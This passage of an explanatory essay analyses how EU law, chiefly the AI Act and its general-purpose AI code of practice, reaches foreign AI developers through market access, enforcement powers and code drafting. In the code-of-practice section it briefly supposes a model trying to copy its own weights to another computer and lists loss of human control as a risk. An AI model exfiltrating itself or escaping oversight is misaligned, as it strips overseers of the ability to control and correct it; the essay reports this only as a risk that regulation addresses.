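# Extraterritorial AI regulation as a say over foreign developers

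## How a market can give outsiders influence over a foreign developer

Extraterritorial AI regulation is the use of one country's law to shape what AI developers do in another. It mostly works through market-access rules, which are conditions a seller must meet before or while offering a product in a territory, wherever the seller is based. The best-known case is the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. A Californian company that wants European customers has to meet the Act's terms, although Californians did not elect the parliament that passed it.

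Such rules address a mismatch between where developers are and where their models can cause harm. Most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are in a few countries. A model trained in San Francisco might help someone in a third country write the malware that shuts down a hospital in Lisbon. The hospital's patients bear part of the risk of the American company's decisions but have no vote in American elections. European governments can ask Washington for stricter law or a treaty, but both depend on Washington's agreement, whereas they can set the terms of sale in Europe without it.

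Two groups have a stake in whether this is legitimate. The first is the people exposed to the risk, such as the patients in Lisbon. Nobody asked them whether they accepted it, so they have a complaint under the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The second is the people whose developers a foreign government regulates, here the Americans. Even if their own legislature has chosen light rules, a law made in Brussels may change what an American company builds for American customers. That affects their self-determination, their right as a people to decide their own laws. For both groups the issue is consent, meaning agreement that they could have refused and that makes permissible what would otherwise wrong them.

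The groups overlap, since Americans also face the risks of American models. But many people have no vote in either Washington or Brussels. Someone in Nairobi, for example, may face the same risk as someone in Lisbon, and a European rule may protect her without giving her any say. A developer that accepts European terms to keep its European customers is making a commercial decision, which doesn't mean that either group has consented.

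### What a state may regulate, and where it may enforce

International law treats making rules differently from enforcing them. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, defines prescriptive jurisdiction as a state's authority to lay down legal norms, and enforcement jurisdiction as its authority to ensure compliance with them. The limits on both still come from the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. A French and a Turkish ship had collided on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and the court had to decide whether Turkey could try a French national over the collision. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it, but that states have "a wide measure of discretion" in making laws. Kamminga thinks the wording about discretion goes further than what states accept, and that a state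 needs a sufficient connection to the conduct it wants to regulate.

Three kinds of connection matter most for AI developers. Territory covers conduct inside a state, including sales to customers there. Nationality covers a state's own citizens and companies, even when they act abroad, so the United States may regulate an American developer's work anywhere. The effects principle covers foreign conduct with substantial consequences inside the state. American courts developed it in competition cases, and European governments long protested against it. The EU's Court of Justice has since adopted its own version, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU* recounts. In *Intel* (2017), the court accepted that EU competition law reaches foreign conduct when an "immediate and substantial effect" in the EU is foreseeable.

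The effects principle could apply to the hospital in Lisbon, because it depends on where the harm occurs and does not require a sale, but it provides a much weaker connection than a sale in Europe would. Kamminga notes that there is no universal agreement on its precise contents, and the *Intel* test would fit badly with a danger that may never come about, or that comes about only through the acts of a criminal somewhere else.

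Several states often have a strong enough connection to the same conduct to regulate it. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, customary international law has no rule for deciding which takes priority. The United States and the European Union could both regulate the same training run, and neither would have to defer to the other.

Under the strict rule on enforcement, European officials cannot search an office in San Francisco without American permission, but they can fine a European subsidiary or bar a product from sale in Europe. The practical force of a law made for a foreign developer therefore depends largely on how much the developer has to lose inside the territory. The EU gets its leverage, meaning its ability to change a developer's conduct, from threatening that loss.

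### Extraterritoriality and territorial extension

Whether a market-access rule is "extraterritorial" depends on the definition. The legal scholar Joanne Scott, quoted in Casolari and Gatti's *The Application of EU Law Beyond Its Borders* (2022), uses the word narrowly, for "a measure triggered by something other than a territorial connection" with the regulating state. She distinguishes this from what she calls territorial extension, where a link to the territory triggers the rule but the regulator must consider conduct or circumstances abroad when applying it.

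*Zuchtvieh* (2015), a case about livestock, shows how an extension works. The Court of Justice held that EU rules on the welfare of animals in transport cover the whole of a journey that begins in the EU, including the part through other countries. The rules apply because the journey starts in the EU, but whether the haulier has complied also depends on what happens to the animals after they leave it. By contrast, the Libertad Act, which the US Congress passed in 1996, could apply to a European firm that had done nothing in the United States. It penalised non-American firms for dealing in property that Cuba had expropriated.

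*Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (Scott, 2014) finds that the EU very rarely enacts extraterritorial legislation in the narrow sense but makes frequent use of territorial extension. The AI Act fits that pattern. Its Article 2 covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market, whether they are established in the Union or in a third country, and *What Happens in Brussels Does Not Stay in Brussels* (Žifčák, 2026) treats the placing on the market as the territorial trigger.

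Some EU financial rules fit the category less clearly because they also apply to contracts between foreign firms if the parties arranged those contracts to evade EU law. Manfredi (2026), in *Territorial Extension in EU Sanctions Law*, treats this as a newer kind of trigger that no longer requires a direct physical link to Europe.

The distinction matters to those being regulated, because a seller can escape a territorial extension by not selling, while the Libertad Act offered no such exit. But Ryngaert (2015), in *Whither Territoriality?*, doubts that the exit helps much when the market is as important as the EU's. Airlines, for example, can hardly choose never to land there. In his view, the EU uses territory as a means of changing conduct elsewhere, and its stricter law then displaces the law of states that may have an equal or stronger connection to that conduct. Both points seem right,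 since Scott's test is about what triggers a rule, and a rule with a local trigger can still greatly affect what people do abroad.

People also disagree about what such rules are for. Marzal (2024), in *The territorial reach of European Union law*, criticises a common picture of the EU as a "global actor" that promotes universal values as far as international law allows. He argues that judges should treat EU law as the law of a particular community and ask which relationships belong to that community. A rule about models sold to people in Lisbon easily passes that test, but a rule meant to make AI safe for the whole world would need further argument.

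### The Brussels effect

A law that binds a company's European sales can also change what the company does in Texas or Japan. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012), which the legal scholar Anu Bradford followed with a book of the same name in 2020, examines how this happens. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through the pull of its market. It is *de facto* when companies voluntarily apply an EU rule worldwide, and *de jure* when other states copy the rule into their own law. The *de facto* effect often comes first, because exporters that already meet the EU standard have a reason to lobby for it at home, where it would also bind their domestic competitors.

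In a shorter version of the argument, Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions:

- **Market size.** What counts is how much a company sells in the regulating market compared with everywhere else, and how easily it could sell elsewhere. An EU directive on scrapped vehicles had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in the EU, while Japanese and Korean manufacturers with a strong presence there adjusted.
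- **Regulatory capacity.** The state needs expert institutions and the power to punish, above all the power to shut non-compliant sellers out.
- **A preference for strict rules.** A company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too, so the strictest regulator prevails. Until the 1980s this was often the United States.
- **Inelastic targets**, meaning targets that cannot move away. A tax on financial transactions can drive trading to another city. Consumers mostly stay where they are, and a rule about what companies may sell them follows the consumers. An AI developer gains nothing under such a rule by moving its laboratory.
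- **Non-divisibility.** It must be legally or technically impossible, or simply too expensive, to keep different standards for different markets.

The first four give a state power over foreign companies' dealings in its own market. Only the fifth carries the standard further.

Bradford denies that any of this amounts to coercion or "regulatory imperialism". She grants that companies would often prefer another rule, but argues that the market gives them "involuntary incentives" to adjust, and that the EU's influence abroad is largely a by-product of building its own single market. The by-product argument has become less convincing than the one about incentives, since Žifčák finds that the recitals of several later EU laws, including the AI Act, show an express intention to govern the behaviour of companies in third countries.

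The standard example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2016. It covers companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor behaviour there. It has also had a *de jure* effect on other countries' laws. Žifčák, using a survey by Ronan Murphy, lists 17 states outside the EU that adopted the GDPR in full or drew on it. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, says that companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide, though he doubts that the pattern will carry over to AI.

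Apple and Google may not be typical. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter tracked the privacy policies of almost 700 webpages for two years from November 2017 and found that most American online services gave European consumers better protection than American ones. This finding is a problem for the theory, because personal data was supposed to be a textbook example of something too costly to handle differently in each market.

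By contrast, *Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) found that 75% of the firms in its sample used the same privacy policy for their American and European websites. Both results can be true, because a single policy may contain rights that only Europeans can use. A shared policy also doesn't guarantee that websites treat all visitors the same way. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports on researchers who loaded the same 525 popular websites from different countries and found 50.5% fewer connections to trackers for visitors in the EU. Software can check a visitor's location and adjust its behavior, which many companies evidently find cheap to do.

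### When a developer complies, leaves or changes its product everywhere

A hypothetical developer earns 100 units of revenue a year, 20 of them in the EU. Serving its EU customers costs 8 units a year, so leaving the EU would reduce its annual profit by 12.

The EU now introduces a rule. To stay in the European market, the developer must pay to make its European product comply. It must also either pay to build and maintain a separate version for Europe, or keep a single version and bear the cost of applying the rule to customers elsewhere who never asked for it. It will choose the cheaper option, and it will stay only if the total cost is below 12.

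| | Meeting the rule in the EU | Keeping a separate EU version | Applying the rule elsewhere | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 3 | 2 | 4 | Comply in the EU only, at a cost of 5 |
| Case B | 3 | 6 | 4 | Comply worldwide, at a cost of 7 |
| Case C | 11 | 2 | 4 | Leave, at a cost of 12 (staying would cost 13) |

Case B is the *de facto* Brussels effect. A second version would save the developer 4 units of cost outside Europe but would cost 6 to maintain. The rule is the same as in case A, and only the cost of splitting the product differs.

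Changing the remaining figures illustrates Bradford's other conditions. Suppose the developer earns 5 units in the EU instead of 20, at the same profit margin. The European business is then worth 3, so the developer leaves rather than pay 5 to comply with the rule in case A. Or suppose the developer still earns 20 but the regulator is weak. If breaking the rule carries a one-in-four chance of a fine of 10, the average loss is 2.5, and a developer that goes by averages will break the rule rather than pay 5 to comply. If the regulator instead catches half of all breaches and shuts the offender out for the year, the average loss rises to 6, so complying costs less.

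How far an AI rule reaches beyond Europe depends largely on which part of the product it touches. A duty to show users a warning is easy to confine to Europe, just as trackers were. A rule about how a developer trains its model is harder to confine, because a separate European version could mean a second training run. Safety tests fall in between. The results hold for the same model wherever it is sold, so extending them to other markets costs little, unless the tests lead the developer to remove an ability that customers elsewhere would pay for.

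The two groups also fare very differently across the three cases. In case A, Europeans get a safer product, but the hospital in Lisbon is still open to an attack prepared with the version sold elsewhere. In case C, the hospital is no better off, and its doctors have also lost the use of the model. The rule changes the model that the attacker would use only in case B. That change also helps the person in Nairobi, but it leaves Americans with a product shaped by a law they had no part in making.

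## The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models made abroad

Most of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT are examples. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the providers of these models through its AI Office.

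### A sale in the EU as the trigger

The duties fall on a model's "provider", the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Article 2 of the *EU AI Act* (2024) covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. "Placing on the market" means first making the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay for it. An American developer with no European office therefore comes under the Act when it opens its service to customers in France. If it later opens the same service in Italy, that doesn't count as a second placing.

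The Act also covers foreign companies that provide or use an AI system if people in the EU use its output, even if nobody sells the system there. Article 2 contains no equivalent for models. Suppose a developer sells its model only in the United States, and a criminal uses it to attack the hospital in Lisbon. Although the harm occurs in Europe, the developer had none of the Act's duties for models, because it never offered the model to Europeans. The EU's legislators based these duties on sales, though they could have tried to rely on the effects principle.

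The Commission interprets the details in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and its *General FAQ* summarises the main tests. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A developer can make a model available as a download, as a cloud service, inside an app or through an interface for other companies' software.

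Many European companies fine-tune American models, training them a little further for a particular purpose. This usually leaves the American developer as the only provider. The European company becomes a provider only if its extra training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and even then it only has to document its own changes. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

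### Use inside the company

A developer may use a new model internally for months before selling it. According to Recital 97, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the Act, the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. A company that used its model only to sort its own engineers' meeting notes would probably be exempt. The recital makes an exception for models with systemic risk, the most capable category, which "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

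Article 2 limits that sentence, which read alone could cover a powerful model used only inside one office in California. The article requires that a model be placed on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Recitals also cannot directly create rights or duties, as the Court of Justice has consistently held, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024).

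In its FAQ, the European Commission takes a middle position, treating internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU. The texts are consistent if, under Recital 97, the makers of the most capable models cannot claim an exemption for internal use, but that use must still have some link to Europe. That seems the most defensible reading, because a recital cannot widen the scope that an article sets.

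The Act largely does not cover the period before a model's launch, even though a thief could already steal the model then and use it against Europeans.

### What every provider must do

Article 53 gives the providers of all general-purpose models four main duties:

- to keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model and how it performed in evaluations, and to give it to the AI Office on request;
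- to give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the content they used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. All of these developers must still have a copyright policy and provide a training summary.

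Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, by written mandate, before the model goes on the market. The AI Office can then address the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking its obligations, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Open-source developers are exempt from this requirement too, unless their models pose systemic risk.

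### Models with systemic risk

The Act reserves its safety duties for the most capable models. It presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the indicative figure for a general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

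A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once a model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even while the Commission considers this argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision.

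Article 55 sets out the extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it. Article 55 doesn't specify which tests or safeguards are enough. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, and a provider that doesn't follow it has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

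### Duties that reach back into training

A sale in Europe triggers all of these duties, but a developer abroad can meet some of them only through work it does earlier, outside Europe. Documentation is a mild example, since keeping a record of a training run doesn't change what the model learns from it. The record has to cover the model's architecture, its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Engineers in Texas who kept no records during training would struggle to reconstruct all this a year later.

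The copyright duty can change what a model is trained on. EU law allows authors and publishers to reserve their rights against text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis that training involves. A provider must have a policy to identify and respect those reservations. Recital 106 extends this duty to every provider that sells in the EU, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying took place. If a French newspaper has reserved its rights, a developer that wants to sell in France should leave the newspaper's articles out of the training data or obtain permission, even if it copies them in Texas and American law allows it.

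This is a territorial extension in Scott's sense, like the *Zuchtvieh* ruling on livestock. The recital's stated purpose is to prevent providers from gaining an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. The law firm Freshfields describes the Act's copyright provisions as apparently aimed at preventing a "race to the bottom" in AI training. The duty therefore concerns fair competition and rights-holders' interests, and adds little to anyone's safety.

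The legal force of Recital 106 is open to dispute. Copyright is territorial, so copying in Texas does not normally infringe European copyright. A developer could argue that a policy "to comply with Union law" need only cover copying that Union law governs, and that a recital cannot extend this duty. The Kluwer Copyright Blog post treats Recital 106 as a guide to interpreting the duty to have a policy, not as a general extension of European copyright rules to foreign training. On that reading, the developer in Texas would not infringe the newspaper's copyright in Europe but could still breach the AI Act by ignoring the reservation.

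If the duty does apply, it will probably affect models sold outside Europe too, because a developer cannot simply delete a newspaper's articles from a finished model. As in case B of the earlier example, American customers would probably get the European version, which here would be a model trained on less material.

The safety duties could reach equally far. Article 55 requires providers to address the sources of systemic risk, including those in a model's development, and according to Recital 110 such risks can arise at any stage of a model's lifecycle. For example, the safest way to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon may be to remove certain scientific papers before training. The security duty also covers the building where the developer keeps the model, which may be a data centre in Texas.

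It remains unclear when these duties begin. According to a question-and-answer page on the code of practice, the AI Office would clarify how they apply during development. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that the final guidelines contain no significant explanation, although they tie every example to the EU market.

### Whose safety counts

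The European Union defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU. The risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and have "a significant impact on the Union market", because of a model's reach or its foreseeable effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate such risks "at Union level", so the public these duties protect is European.

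If a model gave fraudsters a reliable way to empty mobile-money accounts, but the method worked only on Kenyan services, the harm to people in Nairobi could be severe without having a significant impact on the EU market. Article 55 would not require the provider to look for this danger or reduce it, though it would if the same method worked on European banks.

The Act protects the European public, but people anywhere can endanger that public. Article 55 covers risks from a model's use and does not limit this to use inside the EU. An attack on the hospital in Lisbon could just as easily come from an American account, so there is a good argument that a developer selling the same model in France and the United States must apply its safeguards everywhere. People in Nairobi would benefit too if those safeguards also covered the dangers they face.

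A developer could argue that the Act governs only what it offers in Europe. That argument is weak if customers everywhere use the same model, but stronger if the developer has trained a separate version that it never sells in the EU. A developer that found the safety duties burdensome would then have a legal as well as a commercial reason to consider making separate versions for the EU and for other markets.

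### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes. It can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict sales of a model in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. The Act calls these measures requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with one.

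The evaluations can be intrusive. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, the Commission may ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) and the infrastructure that hosts it. It may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also tell the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. European officials don't need to enter an American office for any of this, because the company itself has to give the evaluators access to the model.

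In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the evidence must suggest at first sight that the provider has broken the rules. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

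The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Worldwide turnover includes sales in countries where the Act doesn't apply, so keeping those sales separate from the European business does not lower the limit.

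Even so, the threat of exclusion can be much stronger than the threat of a fine. The hypothetical developer in the previous section had a worldwide revenue of 100 units, and its largest possible fine would be 3. Complying cost 5 in case A, so the developer would save money by breaking the rule if a single fine were the only penalty. Losing the European market would cost it the 12 units of profit it earned there. The Commission could fine a developer again if the breach continued, but its power to stop sales gives it more leverage over a company that earns large profits in Europe.

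Companies that build products on a model can ask the Commission to act against its provider. They can do so through the *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which the Commission published in July 2026. The patients in Lisbon cannot use this channel because they are not downstream providers, even though Article 55 exists largely to protect people like them.

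The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems but didn't change the duties for models, the compute threshold or the fines in Article 101. They also strengthened the AI Office's role in supervising products that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's chatbot. For these products, the AI Office can now inspect business premises, seal records, question staff and impose daily penalties on a company that resists. The right of entry covers only premises in the EU.

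### A developer with no assets in the EU

The European Commission can fine a foreign developer that sells to Europeans over the internet but owns nothing in Europe, though collecting the fine may be difficult. The Commission's procedural rules refer to member states enforcing payment at its request, but a member state can seize only assets within its reach. American courts have traditionally declined to collect fines for foreign governments. The authorised representative does not solve the problem, because Article 101 provides for fines on the provider, and the representative may be no more than a small office with a mandate.

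An unpaid fine would still be a nuisance to a company with plans in Europe. The Commission has five years to enforce it after the decision becomes final, and each attempt to collect restarts the period. A developer that later opened a subsidiary in Dublin or bought a European company could still have to pay.

The more immediate threat to a developer with no European assets is the loss of sales. It may still have many European customers, and an order to stop supplying them would cost it that revenue. If the developer defied the order, the Commission would probably have to rely on businesses inside the EU to stop reselling the model or building on it. Such an order would do little harm to a developer that earns nothing in Europe. If the developer has released its model as a free download, the order might end further downloads from its own site, but it could not erase the copies people had already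 made.

### From a data centre in Texas to customers in France

An example shows how the duties fit together over time. A US developer plans a model that will take 3 × 10^25 operations to train. It trains the model in Texas, uses it internally for three months and then sells access in France. The dates apply if the developer intended to sell in Europe from the start.

| Date | What happens | Which duties bind |
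|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Training begins in Texas | On the Commission's apparent reading, notification by 18 January, because the developer knows that the model will pass the threshold |
| 1 March | Training passes 10^25 operations | Notification by 15 March at the latest, if the developer has not already sent it |
| 1 April | Training ends and staff begin to use the model | Probably no further duties if the use has no link to the EU; the full set if it counts as a placing on the market |
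| By 30 June | The developer prepares its launch | Appointment of an authorised representative in the EU |
| 1 July | The developer sells access in France | All the duties in Articles 53 and 55 |

The notification in January is the most debatable entry. Under the Act's definition, a company is not a provider until it places a model on the market, and Article 2 exempts development before then. The developer could therefore argue that it owes the Commission nothing until July. But in its FAQ, the Commission refers to providers notifying it when they are "developing a model with systemic risk", including models that are still "to be placed on the EU market". The Commission's view also makes better sense of the two-week rule, since a duty to give notice that a model *will* pass the threshold would have little use if it usually began only after the model was on sale. A developer with no plans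 to sell in Europe would have nothing to notify in January, but would need to notify the Commission promptly if it later decided to sell there.

The developer's duties between April and June depend on how its staff use the model. If they use it only to write experimental code in Texas, the use has no link to the EU, and the duties in Articles 53 and 55 probably do not yet apply. Suppose instead that the developer already sells an older chatbot in France, and its staff use the new model to decide which French accounts to suspend for suspected fraud. Customers cannot query the new model, but this use affects the rights of people in the EU. In the Commission's view, the developer has then placed the model on the market in April and should have appointed its representative before doing so.

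By 1 July the developer indisputably needs to have its documentation, copyright policy, training summary, risk assessment and security measures in place. Because the model is new, the developer gets no extra time. It must also have evaluated the model and be ready to report serious incidents. The Commission can ask for the model's weights that same week.

The copyright policy is the hardest to fix at this stage. If the developer adopts it on 30 June, it has already trained the model on the French newspaper's articles. To be safe in July, the developer had to respect the newspaper's reservation when it collected its data before January, though it had not yet offered the model to anyone in Europe.

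If the duties are too expensive, the developer can stop selling in France in September. It would then presumably have no continuing duties for a model that it offers only to Americans, but the Commission could still fine it for any breach over the summer. The limitation period is five years from the end of the breach, and each investigative step restarts it, normally up to a maximum of ten years.

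## The code of practice: who wrote it, who signed it and what changed

The Commission published the general-purpose AI code of practice on 10 July 2025. The code supplies much of the detail that the AI Act leaves open, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can decline to sign it, but the Act still binds them. The people who drafted the code therefore heavily influenced what a Californian company must do in practice to comply with the Act.

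### Who took part in the drafting

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model providers, companies that build on their models, other industry groups, civil society, rightsholders and academics to help draft the code of practice. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals worldwide responded, according to the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024).

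Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. Ten of these chairs and vice-chairs came from EU countries, two from Canada and one from the United States (European Commission, 2024). The best known was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, who chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. None of the thirteen was a national of a country in Africa, Asia or Latin America, although the AI Office had aimed for geographical diversity.

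The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and participants could comment on each at online meetings or in writing. The final code came out more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

Model developers had the most direct access, wherever they were based. They could discuss the text with the chairs in separate workshops during each drafting round, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). The Commission promised everyone else the minutes, but participants did not receive them, according to sources cited in *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl. Fifteen of the companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half, were American. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati,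 2025) reports that the Commission also gave a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest version of the text near the end.

European civil society groups could join the working groups and the plenaries, but Corporate Europe Observatory found that they had little chance to speak. They submitted questions in advance, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when it was too late for more than minor changes. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers. Google was right about the numbers, but a place in an online meeting of hundreds gave a participant much less influence than a workshop with the chairs.

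People outside Europe had no representatives of their own. They could apply to take part, and the AI Office invited foreign public bodies that work on AI risk as observers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. EU governments followed the drafting through the AI Board, which also assessed the final text. Americans at least had a government that could put pressure on Brussels, and the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, Euronews (2025) reported. A similar letter from Kenya's government would probably have carried less weight.

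### What changed between the drafts

The best-documented changes came in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), in which the chairs wrote that feedback had led to "substantial changes". Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers that show some of that feedback.

The second draft separated systemic risks, which providers had to assess, from additional risks, which they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the additional risks, and the third draft moved it there.

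The two companies also objected that the copyright measures reversed the burden of proof. Earlier drafts had required developers to check the copyright status of datasets they got from others. The third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". It also replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with a duty to make reasonable efforts against infringing output.

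None of this proves that the companies' requests caused the changes, since the chairs were weighing comments from hundreds of participants. But the companies did have unusual bargaining power. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU had come to measure the code's success by whether the big American developers signed it. Those developers could therefore put pressure on the EU by threatening an embarrassing refusal, even though the EU can threaten to shut them out of its market.

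Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the assessment of several risks had "suddenly become entirely voluntary" (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*). Reporters Without Borders walked out. The final code requires signatories to consider discrimination, among many other examples, when they list possible risks, but lets them decide whether it counts as systemic. Google and Microsoft thus kept most of what they had asked for. American companies had a say in the European rules, but they represented their own interests, which did not help Americans worried about discrimination by AI models.

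### What signatories promise to do

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

A signatory's obligations begin during development. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it must write a safety framework that divides each of these risks into levels, based on what the model can do, and explains which levels are acceptable. It must also run light tests at set points in training and a full assessment before release. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must stop developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk. Each company sets its own threshold but must justify it to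 the AI Office.

The signatory must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one the signatory has already assessed, or the signatory searched properly and found nobody qualified. The evaluators need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to explain how to make them. After release, the signatory must give outside researchers free access and may not retaliate against those who publish their findings responsibly. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

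The code requires security that can withstand at least a team of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It also requires protection against insiders, including the model itself, which might try to copy its own weights to another computer. These measures apply throughout the model's life, including before its release. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can download.

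If a model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | Days after the signatory learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

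An attack that permanently disabled the hospital in Lisbon would probably fall under the two-day deadline. The measure does not limit the deadline to incidents in Europe, so it could also apply to an attack on a hospital in Nairobi. But the report would go to the AI Office, and the code gives Kenyan authorities no right to see it.

The AI Office also gets a full report on each model, covering the test results and the developer's plans for the next six months. The signatory may black out only what national security law requires, so American secrecy law can limit what the office sees. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office may struggle to use all this information. When the chairs finished the chapter, they called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

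### Who signed and who refused

Signing makes compliance easier to prove. The European Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. The American ones included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow and Writer. The rest were mostly smaller European companies, such as Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The Commission had listed 28 in April; eight of those names were gone by September and one was new, but no frontier developer had left. No Chinese developer appears on either list.

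Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright chapter an overreach. It still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the Act. The second complaint has some merit, because Article 55 doesn't itself require outside evaluators. But Meta had announced in February, months before the text was final, that it would not sign, and Nemitz and Oueslati conclude that the decision had little to do with the code's content. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reports that Meta accepted a separate European code on labelling AI-generated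 content in 2026, so the company doesn't reject such codes on principle.

Refusal might also be risky in the United States. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that American judges could treat the code as the standard of reasonable care, which would make it harder for a company that ignored it to defend itself in a negligence case. That would give companies a reason to follow the code apart from access to the European market, but it is only a prediction about what courts will do.

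### Predictions of a Brussels effect for AI

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a detailed forecast made while the Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected parts of the Act to have both a de facto and a de jure Brussels effect. Markus Anderljung later became one of the code's vice-chairs.

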